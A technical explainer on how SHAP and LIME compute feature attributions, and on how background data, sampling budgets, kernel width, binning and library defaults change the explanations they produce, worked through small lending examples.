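# How settings and small evaluation sets affect SHAP and LIME explanations

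## How SHAP and LIME explain a prediction, and how explanations are scored

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each takes a trained model and one input and returns a number for every input feature, meant to show how much that feature contributed to the output. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP need no access to the model's internals. They change the input many times, record the model's outputs, and use them to estimate each feature's contribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

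People usually read the output as a ranked list of reasons, but the list can change from one run to the next. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lending. A neural network trained on the German Credit data, a standard set of about a thousand loan applications, rejects an applicant called Alice with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. Another run, on the same model and application, ranks savings status, checking-account status and credit history as the top three. The advice Alice would get about what to change before reapplying therefore depends on random draws inside the software.

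### Local attributions and the Shapley value

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input with its $d$ features, and $f(x)$ for the output, say the probability of refusal. A local attribution is a number $\phi_i$ that a method gives to feature $i$ for this one prediction. Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME, SHAP and several older methods all describe the model by the same kind of formula,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i ,$$

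where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ keeps its actual value and 0 if some stand-in replaces it. The methods differ in how they find the $\phi_i$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading these numbers as causal effects. An attribution describes how the model's output depends on an entry in the application form, relative to some reference, and it becomes a causal statement only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

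SHAP takes its numbers from the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. Here the players are the features. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that keep the values they have in $x$ while stand-ins replace the rest, and $v(S)$ is the model's output in that situation. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

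with $N$ the set of all features. The bracket holds the change in output when feature $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the features join one at a time in random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change that feature $i$ brings, over all orders of joining.

With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

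$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})],$$

and the same for $\phi_2$ with the indices exchanged. Sarpong and Commey use the small model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. One can think of it as a lender that refuses only when two warning flags are both up. Let the stand-in for each feature be 0. Then $v$ is 0 for the empty coalition and for either flag alone, and 1 for both together, so $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12$. Now let the stand-ins be 1 for the first flag and 0 for the second. The first flag is up in any case, $v(\{2\})$ rises to 1, and the attributions become 0 and 1. Model, input and prediction are all as before. The arithmetic is right both times; the comparison is with a different applicant.

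Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only attribution of this additive form with three properties: the attributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution grows. This theorem, often cited as a reason to trust SHAP, applies to a given $v$ and does not show which $v$ to use.

### From background rows to a regression

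Most models cannot accept an application with blanks in it, so SHAP needs a supply of stand-ins. It takes them from background data, a set of rows that usually comes from the training set, and averages:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\bigl[f(x_S, Z_{N \setminus S})\bigr].$$

To value a coalition $S$, the software keeps the features in $S$ as they are in $x$, takes the other features from a background row $Z$, and runs the model on the result. It repeats this for every background row and averages the outputs. Hwang and colleagues describe an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To value the coalition that contains only payment history, the software keeps "good" and takes savings and loan size from each background applicant in turn. The value of the empty coalition is the model's average output over the background, and the value of the full coalition is $f(x)$.

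If the background for the two-flag model has two rows, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, the second flag alone now has the value $\tfrac12$, because the first flag is 1 in one of the two rows. The attributions are $\tfrac14$ for the first flag and $\tfrac34$ for the second, halfway between the attributions that each row gives when used alone.

Lundberg and Lee's own definition of SHAP instead fills in the features outside $S$ with values that are likely given the features in $S$, and treats the independent pasting above as a simplification. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only if the features are independent. KernelSHAP, the estimator that works on any model, uses the simplification by default.

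An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ coalitions, which is 65,536 for the sixteen features of the German Credit data. KernelSHAP gets round this by treating coalitions as observations in a regression. Each coalition becomes a row of ones and zeros, its value $v(S)$ becomes the outcome, and the software fits the linear formula $g$ to these rows by weighted least squares. The weights depend only on the size of the coalition. With four features, a coalition of one or three gets weight $\tfrac14$ and a coalition of two gets $\tfrac18$, so the nearly empty and nearly full coalitions count most. The weights of the empty and the full coalition are infinite, which in practice means that the fit must reproduce both of their values exactly. Lundberg and Lee showed that if every coalition enters this regression, the coefficients are the Shapley values. (The two-flag example bears this out: the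 regression returns $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$.)

With more than a handful of features, the software samples coalitions instead of evaluating all of them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) uses 1,500 sampled coalitions to explain an income classifier with twelve features, averaging each coalition over 40 background rows. One explanation therefore requires up to 60,000 composite inputs, even though 1,500 samples cannot cover all 4,096 possible coalitions.

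### LIME's local line

LIME rests on a different idea. However curved a model is overall, a straight line may describe it well enough close to $x$. The software first draws a number of altered copies of the input. For text it drops words at random, for images it greys out patches, and for tables it draws new feature values using statistics of the training data. It then queries the model on each copy $z$ and gives the copy a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original:

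$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The parameter $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A copy at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at twice that distance about 0.02, so $\sigma$ in effect decides what counts as nearby. Finally the software fits a linear model $g$ that makes the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible, where $z'$ is the copy in the simplified form shown to the user, for instance which words are present. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of features that may appear in $g$, so that a person can take the result in. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. They concede that where the model bends sharply even close to $x$, no linear explanation may be faithful.

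KernelSHAP and LIME solve nearly the same regression with different weights. LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the original. KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric, so a coalition that keeps only one feature of $x$ gets the same weight as a coalition that drops only one. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are chosen heuristically and do not yield Shapley values.

The outputs also have different units. Because KernelSHAP reproduces the values of the empty and full coalitions, its attributions satisfy

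$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_Z[f(Z)],$$

the prediction minus the average prediction over the background. If $f$ is a probability, they are shares of a difference in probability. A LIME coefficient is a slope. In Patel's set-up it gives the change in output per standard deviation of the feature. (That is with LIME's automatic binning switched off. By default the software cuts each continuous feature into quartiles, and a coefficient then refers to membership of a bin.)

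SHAP and LIME can give very different attributions even when both describe a model correctly. Suppose a linear model raises the probability of approval by 0.005 for each thousand euros of income, and that incomes average 40 thousand with a standard deviation of 20 thousand. SHAP gives income an attribution of 0 for an applicant on 40 thousand, because that is the average, and 0.20 for an applicant on 80 thousand. LIME gives roughly 0.10 to both, the effect of one standard deviation of income, because the slope is the same everywhere. Patel puts the two methods on one scale by dividing each attribution by the sum of all absolute attributions, but the applicant on average income still gets zero from SHAP and a positive number from LIME. The two methods can even rank the features of such a model differently.

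### Scores for faithfulness

No one knows the true attributions for a real model, so researchers test explanations indirectly. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language models that highlight the evidence behind an answer, distinguishes two properties such a test might measure. An explanation is plausible if people agree with it, and faithful if the highlighted parts influenced the prediction. To score faithfulness, researchers usually remove features and compare the model's response with what the explanation implies.

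Let $R$ be the set of features that the explanation ranks highest, $x_R$ the input with only those features, $x_{\setminus R}$ the input without them, and $f$ the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Two common scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R).$$

If a model refuses Alice with probability 0.90, and with probability 0.55 once her three top-ranked features are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. If those three features alone give 0.85, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, which are easy to mix up. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, give both formulas correctly but swap their verbal descriptions. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best measures, and said that how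 to measure faithfulness was an open question.

Both scores depend on how many features go into $R$. A deletion curve avoids fixing that number. It removes the features one after another, highest attribution first, and plots the output at each step. With $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ removals, the area under the curve is

$$A_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}.$$

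A small area under the deletion curve means that the output fell early, as it should if the top-ranked features contributed most to the prediction. An insertion curve adds features to an empty input, so a large area is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output at a single point on the deletion curve, provided both measures remove features by the same rule.

In tabular data, a loan application with a column missing is not a valid input, whereas a sentence can still be read with a word deleted. The evaluator therefore has to choose replacement values, as SHAP does, which gives the score its own settings. Different scores can also rank explanations differently.

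Another approach is to intervene on each feature separately, measure the change $\Delta_i$ in the output, and compute a rank correlation between changes and attributions. Spearman's coefficient, the usual choice, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

when there are no ties, where $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the ranks of feature $i$ in the two lists and $n$ is the number of features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compute it twice, once on absolute values, to see whether the features with large attributions have large effects, and once on signed values, to see whether the direction is right. Their features are components of the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They switched each component off or turned it up, and recorded how the model's preference for the word "wonderful"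 over "awful" shifted.

In one comparison over 116 components, SHAP had a correlation of 0.279 for importance and −0.157 for direction, though the direction result was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A single combined score would have hidden that difference. This is a hard test for SHAP because the attributions explained a small classifier trained on those components, while the interventions measured the language model itself. A low correlation may mean only that the classifier and the language model rely on different components. Even if both methods were applied to the same model, their results could still differ, because removing one feature while keeping all the others measures its contribution to one coalition, while a Shapley value averages its contributions over all coalitions. In the two-flag model with stand-ins of 0, removing either flag lowers the output by 1, but each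 flag has an attribution of $\tfrac12$.

### Target quantity and sampling error

An attribution can change for two reasons that call for different remedies. The target quantity is the value that a method would return under given settings if it could sample without limit. The sampling error is the gap between that value and what one run returns:

$$\text{reported attribution} = \text{target quantity} + \text{sampling error}.$$

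For SHAP, the target quantity depends on the background data, the rule for filling in absent features, and what counts as a feature. Patel's classifier, for example, converts its categorical columns into yes-or-no indicators, giving 106 columns in total. If SHAP had used those columns as features, occupation would have received fifteen attributions instead of one. For LIME, the target quantity depends on the kernel width, the distance function, the distribution of the altered copies, binning, and the cap on the number of features. The number of sampled coalitions or copies and the random seed affect the sampling error. More sampling reduces that error but does not change the target quantity, so close agreement between reruns is not evidence that the settings suit the question.

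Background data can either define the target quantity or introduce sampling error. A lender may want to compare Alice with all the applicants in the training set, but let the software draw 100 of them at random to save time. The full training set then defines the target quantity, and the random draw adds sampling error. If the lender instead deliberately picks 100 approved applicants, those rows define the target quantity. Hwang and colleagues draw a new random background of 100 rows for each rerun. The differences between these runs are sampling error if the full training set is the target. Each run also estimates the exact Shapley values for its own 100 rows, with some error from sampling coalitions. Alice can't learn from a printed list of reasons which 100 people the software compared her with.

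## Theory: what SHAP's background data and sampling budget determine

The choice of background rows changes SHAP's answer even when nothing in the calculation is random. Take the two-flag model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ again, and let the background be the single row $(0,1)$, an applicant whose second flag is up and whose first is down. The model's output for this applicant is 0. Giving the row Alice's value for the first flag turns it into $(1,1)$ and the output into 1. Giving it her value for the second flag changes nothing, because that flag is up already. The attributions are therefore $(1,0)$. The single row $(1,0)$ gives $(0,1)$, as before. With both rows in the background, the coalition values are

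$$v(\varnothing)=\tfrac{0+0}{2}=0,\qquad v(\{1\})=\tfrac{1+0}{2}=\tfrac12,\qquad v(\{2\})=\tfrac{0+1}{2}=\tfrac12,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=1,$$

and each flag gets $\tfrac12$.

All of these are exact Shapley values, so more computation would not make them agree. Hwang and colleagues therefore treat the background distribution as part of the estimand, their word for the target quantity. A reader also cannot infer the background from the attributions. For example, a background of the single row $(0,0)$ also gives $\tfrac12$ to each flag, although that applicant differs from both of the others.

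Shortcuts that shrink the background can change the target as well. For larger problems, the documentation of the SHAP library, the Python software that most people use to compute these attributions, suggests a single reference value or a k-means summary, which replaces the rows by a few weighted cluster centres. Suppose the lender replaces the rows $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ by their mean, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The empty coalition now has the value $\tfrac14$, each flag alone has $\tfrac12$, and the attributions come to $\tfrac38$ each. Their total has dropped from 1 to $\tfrac34$, because the model's output for the average applicant is not its average output over applicants. (For a linear model the two would agree.)

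Hwang and colleagues make the same distinction for k-means. Randomly drawn rows give attributions that approximate those for the full training set, whereas cluster centres approximate different values, so runs can agree closely with each other and still be far from the full-data answer. Patel avoided cluster centres because the income data store occupation as an integer code. A centre can fall between two codes, and the classifier would then receive a row with no valid occupation.

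### How the error shrinks with more rows

Each coalition value is an average over background rows, and the Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants. The attribution for a whole background is therefore the average of the attributions that its rows would give one at a time:

$$\phi_i(x;\mathcal D)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[\phi_i(x;Z)\bigr].$$

If the software draws $K$ rows independently from $\mathcal D$, the standard error of the attribution to feature $i$ is $\sigma_i/\sqrt K$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the single-row attributions. Suppose the lender wants the average attributions over both rows above but draws only one of them. Half of the runs return $(1,0)$ and half return $(0,1)$, so no single run returns the correct answer, $(1/2,1/2)$, although the runs average to it.

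People mostly read the order of the features, so the error that matters is the error in the gap between two attributions. Let 52.5% of the reference population look like $(0,1)$ and 47.5% like $(1,0)$. The gap $\phi_1-\phi_2$ is $+1$ for a row of the more common kind and $-1$ for the other. It averages 0.05 and has a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. With 100 rows the standard error of the gap is $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, twice the gap itself, and the chance that a run puts the flags in the wrong order is about

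$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.05}{0.1}\right)=\Phi(-0.5)\approx 0.31,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. (Counting the combinations exactly gives 27% reversals and 7% ties; the normal approximation in effect splits the ties.) Two analysts who each draw their own 100 rows would disagree about the leading feature roughly 43% of the time. With 400 rows the reversal rate is still 16%, and it takes about 1,100 rows to get it down to 5%.

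The official SHAP tutorials widely use 100 background rows, according to Hwang and colleagues. That is plenty if the gap is large, since a true gap of 0.3 with the same spread would come out reversed in about one run in 700. Whether 100 rows are enough therefore depends on the applicant and the pair of features. As expected, experiments have found that explanations become more stable as the background grows.

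The square-root rule needs two small amendments in practice. First, drawing rows without replacement makes the error slightly smaller, by about 6% for 100 rows out of 800. Second, when the library's link setting is used to express attributions in log-odds, the library averages the probabilities before converting them. If two composite inputs have outputs of 0.5 and 0.9, the log-odds of their average are 0.85, while the average of their log-odds is 1.10. The attribution for a background is then no longer the plain average over its rows, and a small background adds some bias to the random error.

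### Filling features independently or conditionally

Replacing the left-out features with a background row's values ignores any dependence between features, and this is the most disputed part of SHAP's definition. Suppose the two flags in the lender's data always match, with half of the applicants at $(0,0)$ and half at $(1,1)$. The model $x_1x_2$ and a simpler model that returns $x_1$ regardless of the second flag then give the same output for every applicant, and differ only at $(1,0)$, which never occurs in the data.

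Independent filling builds $(1,0)$ anyway, by combining Alice's first flag with the second flag of a $(0,0)$ applicant. Conditional filling uses

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

the average output among applicants who share Alice's values for the features in $S$. Once one flag is up the other must be up too, so this rule never leaves the data. The attributions at $(1,1)$ are:

| Filling rule | Model $x_1x_2$ | Model $x_1$ |
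|---|---|---|
| Independent | $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ | $(\tfrac12,0)$ |
| Conditional | $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ | $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ |

The right-hand column shows why one might choose independent filling. The model $x_1$ ignores the second flag, and only independent filling gives that flag zero attribution. The SHAP code comments call this staying "true to the model", meaning that a feature gets credit only if the model uses it. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden characteristic needs this property. Conditional filling can give a large attribution to a feature the model doesn't use, even when the flags aren't perfect copies. If each flag is up for half of the applicants, and 90% of those with the second flag up also have the first up, the conditional attributions for the model $x_1$ are 0.30 and 0.20, so two fifths of the credit goes to the unused flag.

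The top row shows why one might prefer conditional filling. The two models make identical decisions about everyone, yet independent filling gives them different explanations because they would treat an applicant who can't exist differently. A model has no training data for such applicants, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that an adversary can hide a biased model behind harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations by controlling its behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Similarly, a lender in the table who replaces $x_1$ with $x_1x_2$ halves the first flag's attribution without changing any real decision.

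According to Patel's summary, Aas and colleagues found that assuming independence gives inaccurate Shapley values when features are dependent, and they proposed conditional estimates instead. This finding measures accuracy against the conditional values, a standard that a defender of independent filling would dispute. Patel reports that Chen and colleagues, in *True to the Model or True to the Data*, argued that the two rules answer different questions and that neither is correct for every purpose. The small example supports them. An explanation should distinguish the two models for someone asking what the function computes, but not for someone asking what a flag reveals about the likely decision in the actual population, because the models are the same for that purpose.

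Conditional filling is also harder to carry out than independent filling, which needs only a list of rows. Sarpong and Commey note that it requires estimating a conditional expectation for every coalition. Among a thousand loan applicants with sixteen features, few if any will match Alice on eight of them. The analyst therefore has to model how the features depend on each other, and errors in that model affect the attributions.

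### Sampling coalitions

Background rows settle what each coalition is worth. With many features KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of coalitions, and that sample adds an error of its own. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied how large this error is and how it behaves. The weight of a coalition $S$ in the regression is

$$\mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With sixteen features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of $\tfrac1{16}$, and a coalition of eight has a weight of about 0.000018, some 3,400 times smaller. According to Covert and Lee, the software draws coalitions with probability proportional to these weights, then fits an unweighted regression to the draws. Almost a third of the draws fall on the 32 coalitions that contain only one feature or omit only one. The 12,870 coalitions of eight features together account for less than 4% of the draws,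 or about 39 out of 1,024.

Write each drawn coalition as a column $z_j$ of ones and zeros. The regression needs two averages over the $n$ draws,

$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n z_jz_j^{\top},\qquad \hat b=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n z_j\,\bigl[v(z_j)-v(\varnothing)\bigr],$$

and the estimated attributions are

$$\hat\phi=\hat A^{-1}\bigl(\hat b-\lambda\mathbf 1\bigr),$$

with the number $\lambda$ set so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. $\hat A$ records how often features turn up together in the sampled coalitions, and $\hat b$ brings in the model's outputs. Both vary from run to run.

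Covert and Lee proved that this estimator converges to the Shapley values as $n$ grows, but they could not derive its bias or variance because the formula multiplies one random quantity by the inverse of another. For comparison, they built a second estimator that replaces $\hat A$ with its exact expected value, which can be computed from the sampling probabilities without running the model. The only random part left is a simple average, so the second estimator is unbiased and its variance falls as $1/n$, which means that halving the error takes four times as many coalitions.

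To compare the estimators, they explained one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times with each and split the squared error into bias and variance. Variance made up nearly all of the error for both. The original had practically no bias and a clearly lower variance. They confirmed this pattern on further predictions and two more datasets, and they recommend using the original. They hypothesized from the curves that its variance also falls as $1/n$, but did not prove it.

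The additive case helps to explain why the original does better. If the coalition values are purely additive, as they are for a linear model, then $v(z)=v(\varnothing)+z^{\top}\phi$ and $\hat b=\hat A\phi$. The random matrix cancels, and the regression returns $\phi$ exactly once the draws are varied enough for $\hat A$ to have an inverse. The matrix does not cancel in the unbiased version, so its estimates stay noisy. KernelSHAP's coalition error therefore comes from interactions between features, and a model with few interactions needs few coalitions.

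The background error does not cancel in this way. For a linear model with coefficient $w_i$, the attribution is $w_i(x_i-\bar Z_i)$, where $\bar Z_i$ is the feature's mean over the background rows, and that mean changes with every draw of rows. Since the coalition estimate has almost no bias, the two errors add roughly as

$$\text{variance}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{c}{n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread between rows and $c$ depends on the interactions. Raising $n$ reduces only the second term. In the example with a gap of 0.05, a lender who keeps 100 background rows and evaluates a million coalitions still gets the order wrong in about 31% of runs. Other sampling schemes can make $c$ smaller, for instance by drawing each coalition together with its complement, which Covert and Lee recommend, but they leave the first term as it is.

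The computation a run requires grows with the product of $K$ and $n$. Hwang and colleagues used 100 rows and 1,024 coalitions on a credit dataset with ten features. A single run over its 9,000 test cases took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, and their five reruns took about 120 hours.

### When every coalition fits

There are $2^d$ coalitions for $d$ features, which means 256 for eight features, 1,024 for ten and 65,536 for sixteen. If the budget covers all of them, the regression returns the exact Shapley values for the chosen background, the term $c/n$ disappears, and only the draw of the background rows is still random. If the user also fixes the rows, two runs give the same values. The R package kernelshap uses all coalitions by default for up to eight features. Its manual describes the results as exact "with respect to the selected background data". Exact values for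 100 random rows still include the error from sampling those rows.

Hwang and colleagues capped their budget at 1,024 coalitions. This covered every coalition for three of their four datasets, which have eight or ten features. German Credit has sixteen features, so the cap allowed at most 1.6% of its coalitions. They also found that the seed meant to control the coalition draw had no effect when the software was sampling. Differences between their German Credit runs therefore mix background error with coalition error, and they do not attribute the differences to the background alone. Their full-data reference for German Credit is also an approximation, since it uses the whole training set as background but the same cap of 1,024 coalitions.

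### What the regression penalty does

The library can also add a lasso, or $\ell_1$, penalty of $\alpha\sum_i|\phi_i|$ to the regression, a step that the formulas above leave out. This penalty makes small coefficients exactly zero. The SHAP documentation describes the procedure as a debiased lasso, in which the penalty selects some features and the library then re-estimates their coefficients to remove the shrinkage that the penalty caused.

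Patel switched off the penalty for two reasons that apply to any study of rankings. First, every feature the penalty drops gets an attribution of exactly zero, so these features tie. A rank correlation then depends on how the software breaks ties, and two explanations can seem to agree about features whose attributions were not estimated in either. Second, a feature near the cut-off may get a small attribution in one run and zero in the next. This change in feature selection can be mistaken for a change in how the model uses the feature.

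Patel also objected that the penalty breaks additivity. According to the library's documentation, the attributions still sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Which is right depends on what the software does after selecting features. For example, an additive model might have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02, which sum to 0.42, and the penalty might drop the third feature. If the software only deletes that feature, the remaining values sum to 0.40 and additivity fails. If it re-estimates the other two so that they sum to 0.42, additivity holds, but they become 0.31 and 0.11, which are no longer the Shapley values.

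The distortion is trivial with three features. But if an additive model has 100 features, the penalty keeps ten, and the 90 dropped features contribute 0.002 each, then under the same condition the ten kept features absorb 0.18 in total, or 0.018 each. Checking that the attributions add up would not reveal this distortion.

### Defaults in the shap library

SHAP's KernelExplainer class, which implements KernelSHAP, samples $2d+2048$ coalitions by default. The SHAP documentation describes this setting, `nsamples`, as the number of times to re-evaluate the model, which is easy to misread because each coalition needs one model output per background row. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a guide to another explanation toolkit, describes it more plainly as the number of subsets and encourages users to experiment with it. The newest full release of SHAP is version 0.52.0 of 28 May 2026, according to its *Release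 notes* (2026), and the notes for release candidate 0.53.0 list no change to the defaults described here.

The default penalty, `num_features(10)`, keeps the ten top features. Together the two defaults have these consequences:

| Features | Coalitions | Default budget | Share covered, at most | Attributions set to zero, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 2,064 | all | 0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,068 | all | 0 |
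| 11 | 2,048 | 2,070 | all | 1 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,072 | 51% | 2 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2,080 | 3.2% | 6 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,088 | 0.2% | 10 |

In the row for eleven features, the budget covers every coalition, so the software could compute the exact Shapley values, but the documented default still sets one of them to zero. The ten-feature rule applies however many coalitions the software evaluates, so it changes the quantity being estimated. With more than ten features, a user who accepts the defaults is therefore generally not estimating Shapley values. Setting `l1_reg` to 0, as Patel did, avoids this.

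The penalty's default changed in version 0.47.0, released in March 2025. Before that, the library selected features by the Akaike information criterion, which weighs the quality of fit against the number of coefficients, but only when the sample covered less than 20% of the coalitions. At the default budget, this rule applied with fourteen or more features. Patel cites the rule as the library's default and as a reason for switching the penalty off, but that study sampled 1,500 of 4,096 coalitions, or 37%, so the rule would not have applied. The current default would have set two of the twelve attributions to zero.

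Most users probably didn't notice the change. A warning preserved in an old tutorial for the Contextual AI toolkit announced it for version 0.29, and the only breaking change listed in the release notes for 0.47.0 concerns bar plots. This setting is the first thing to check when comparing KernelSHAP results from before and after March 2025 on more than ten features.

Background data also have a hidden default. KernelExplainer uses the rows that the user supplies, and in the same old tutorial it gave a warning about slow run times when it received 891 of them. Newer code often uses the general `shap.Explainer` interface with the independent masker, which replaces masked features with values from the background data. By default, this masker keeps at most 100 rows, so if the user supplies 30,000, it draws a sample of 100.

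According to the SHAP documentation, the function that draws the rows has a fixed seed of 0, so every call on the same data returns the same 100 rows. Agreement between reruns therefore doesn't measure the error from an unrepresentative sample, because every run uses the same rows. In the two-flag example, a lender whose 100 rows happened to reverse the order would see the wrong flag ranked first every time. Since version 0.42 the function has drawn rows without replacement, so upgrading from an earlier version may change which rows the same seed selects.

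In *improve transparency concerning background samples*, the maintainer CloseChoice (2024) proposed that the library warn users whose background exceeds the limit and tell them how to raise it. Version 0.52.0 logs the subsampling, but at the "info" level, which Python hides by default. Most people who pass in a full training set will therefore still not learn that the software used only 100 rows.

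## Theory: what LIME's neighbourhood settings determine

LIME describes how a model's output changes near the input, so its target quantity depends on what counts as near. Take a model with one feature, $f(x)=x^3-3x$, and explain it at $x=0$. The curve falls there with a slope of −3, turns at $x=1$ and rises steeply after that. Let the neighbourhood be Gaussian, centred at 0, with an effective standard deviation $s$, meaning the spread of the copies after weighting. The least-squares line then has the slope

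$$\frac{\mathbb E[x f(x)]}{\mathbb E[x^2]}=\frac{\mathbb E[x^4]-3\,\mathbb E[x^2]}{s^2}=\frac{3s^4-3s^2}{s^2}=3s^2-3 .$$

The slope is −2.97 at $s=0.1$, zero at $s=1$ and +9 at $s=2$. For the same model at the same point, an analyst could therefore report that the feature lowers the output, has no effect or raises it, and each report would be correct for the neighbourhood used.

Drawing more copies makes the estimated slope more precise but does not remove its dependence on $s$. With $n$ copies drawn from the neighbourhood, the standard error of the slope is about $6.5\,s^2/\sqrt n$, which for 5,000 copies is 0.09 at $s=1$ and 0.37 at $s=2$. A hundred times as many copies would cut both errors to a tenth, but the slopes would still be 0 and 9, so the analyst has to choose $s$ on other grounds.

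### Where the copies come from and what counts as near

The documentation of the LIME library, the Python package that implements the method, gives these defaults for tables:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Centre of the sampling | mean of the training data |
| Continuous features | cut into quartile bins |
| Distance | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns |
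| Number of copies | 5,000 |
| Fitted model | ridge regression |
| Features in the explanation | at most 10 |
| Random seed | not fixed |

By default, LIME spreads the perturbed copies over the whole range of the training data and uses only the weights to emphasise those that resemble the input. The `sample_around_instance` option centres the sampling on the input instead. However, in *lime tabular*, a public copy of an older version of the library's code for tables, this option works only when binning is off. Binning is on by default, so a user who changes only `sample_around_instance` gets the same neighbourhood as before, without a warning.

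With binning on, the software picks one of the four quartile bins for each feature, with roughly equal probability, and draws a value inside that bin from a truncated Gaussian. It treats the features independently, so it can produce the same impossible applicants as SHAP's independent filling. The model receives the drawn values, but the regression receives only ones and zeros, where a one means the feature is in the same bin as Alice's. The distance between a copy and Alice is then the square root of the number of features in a different bin from hers, so a loan one euro over the border of her bin is as far away as the largest loan in the data. With binning off, the software measures distance in standard deviations, and a mismatch in a categorical feature counts as one standard deviation.

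LIME's default kernel width is $0.75\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features. The code computes it as `np.sqrt(training_data.shape[1]) * .75`, and Snyk's *How to use lime*, a collection of code examples, quotes the same line from the official repository. Two 2020 papers by Garreau and von Luxburg give different formulas. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, a mathematical study of the default algorithm, gives $\sqrt{0.75d}$, and *Explaining the Explainer* gives $0.75d$. For sixteen features, the default width is 3, while the papers' formulas give 3.46 and 12 respectively.

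The code also takes a square root that is missing from the kernel formula in the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. With $w$ for the library's width, the weight is

$$\pi=\sqrt{\exp(-D^2/w^2)}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

so a copy at a distance of one width has a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.37. A copy that differs from Alice in all $d$ bins has $D^2=d$, and under the default width its weight is $\exp(-d/1.125d)\approx0.41$, whatever the number of features. A copy that shares none of Alice's bins therefore still counts 41% as much as Alice herself. At the same time, the chance that a copy lands in all sixteen of her bins is about one in four billion.

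Default LIME on tabular data is therefore hardly local. With sixteen features, the copies that share Alice's bin for any given feature carry 26.1% of the total weight, compared with 25% if every copy had equal weight. The mistaken width $\sqrt{0.75d}$ gives 25.8%, so the error barely affects the theory that uses it.

Switching binning off restores a slope but not locality. If copies come from a Gaussian around the training mean, the formulas in Garreau and von Luxburg give the weighted neighbourhood a centre and a variance of

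$$\frac{x}{1+w^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{w^2}{1+w^2},$$

with everything in standard deviations from the mean. At the default width for sixteen features, an applicant whose income is two standard deviations above average gets a line fitted to a population centred only 0.2 above average, with a spread of 0.95. With `sample_around_instance` on, the centre is right, but the spread is still 0.95.

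For a single feature, the default width is 0.75 and the spread is 0.6 standard deviations, so $s$ in the cubic example is 0.6 times the standard deviation of the training data. If the data are centred at 0, a standard deviation of 1 gives $s=0.6$ and a slope of −1.92, while a standard deviation of 2 gives $s=1.2$ and a slope of +1.32. The sign of the default explanation therefore depends on how widely the training data are spread.

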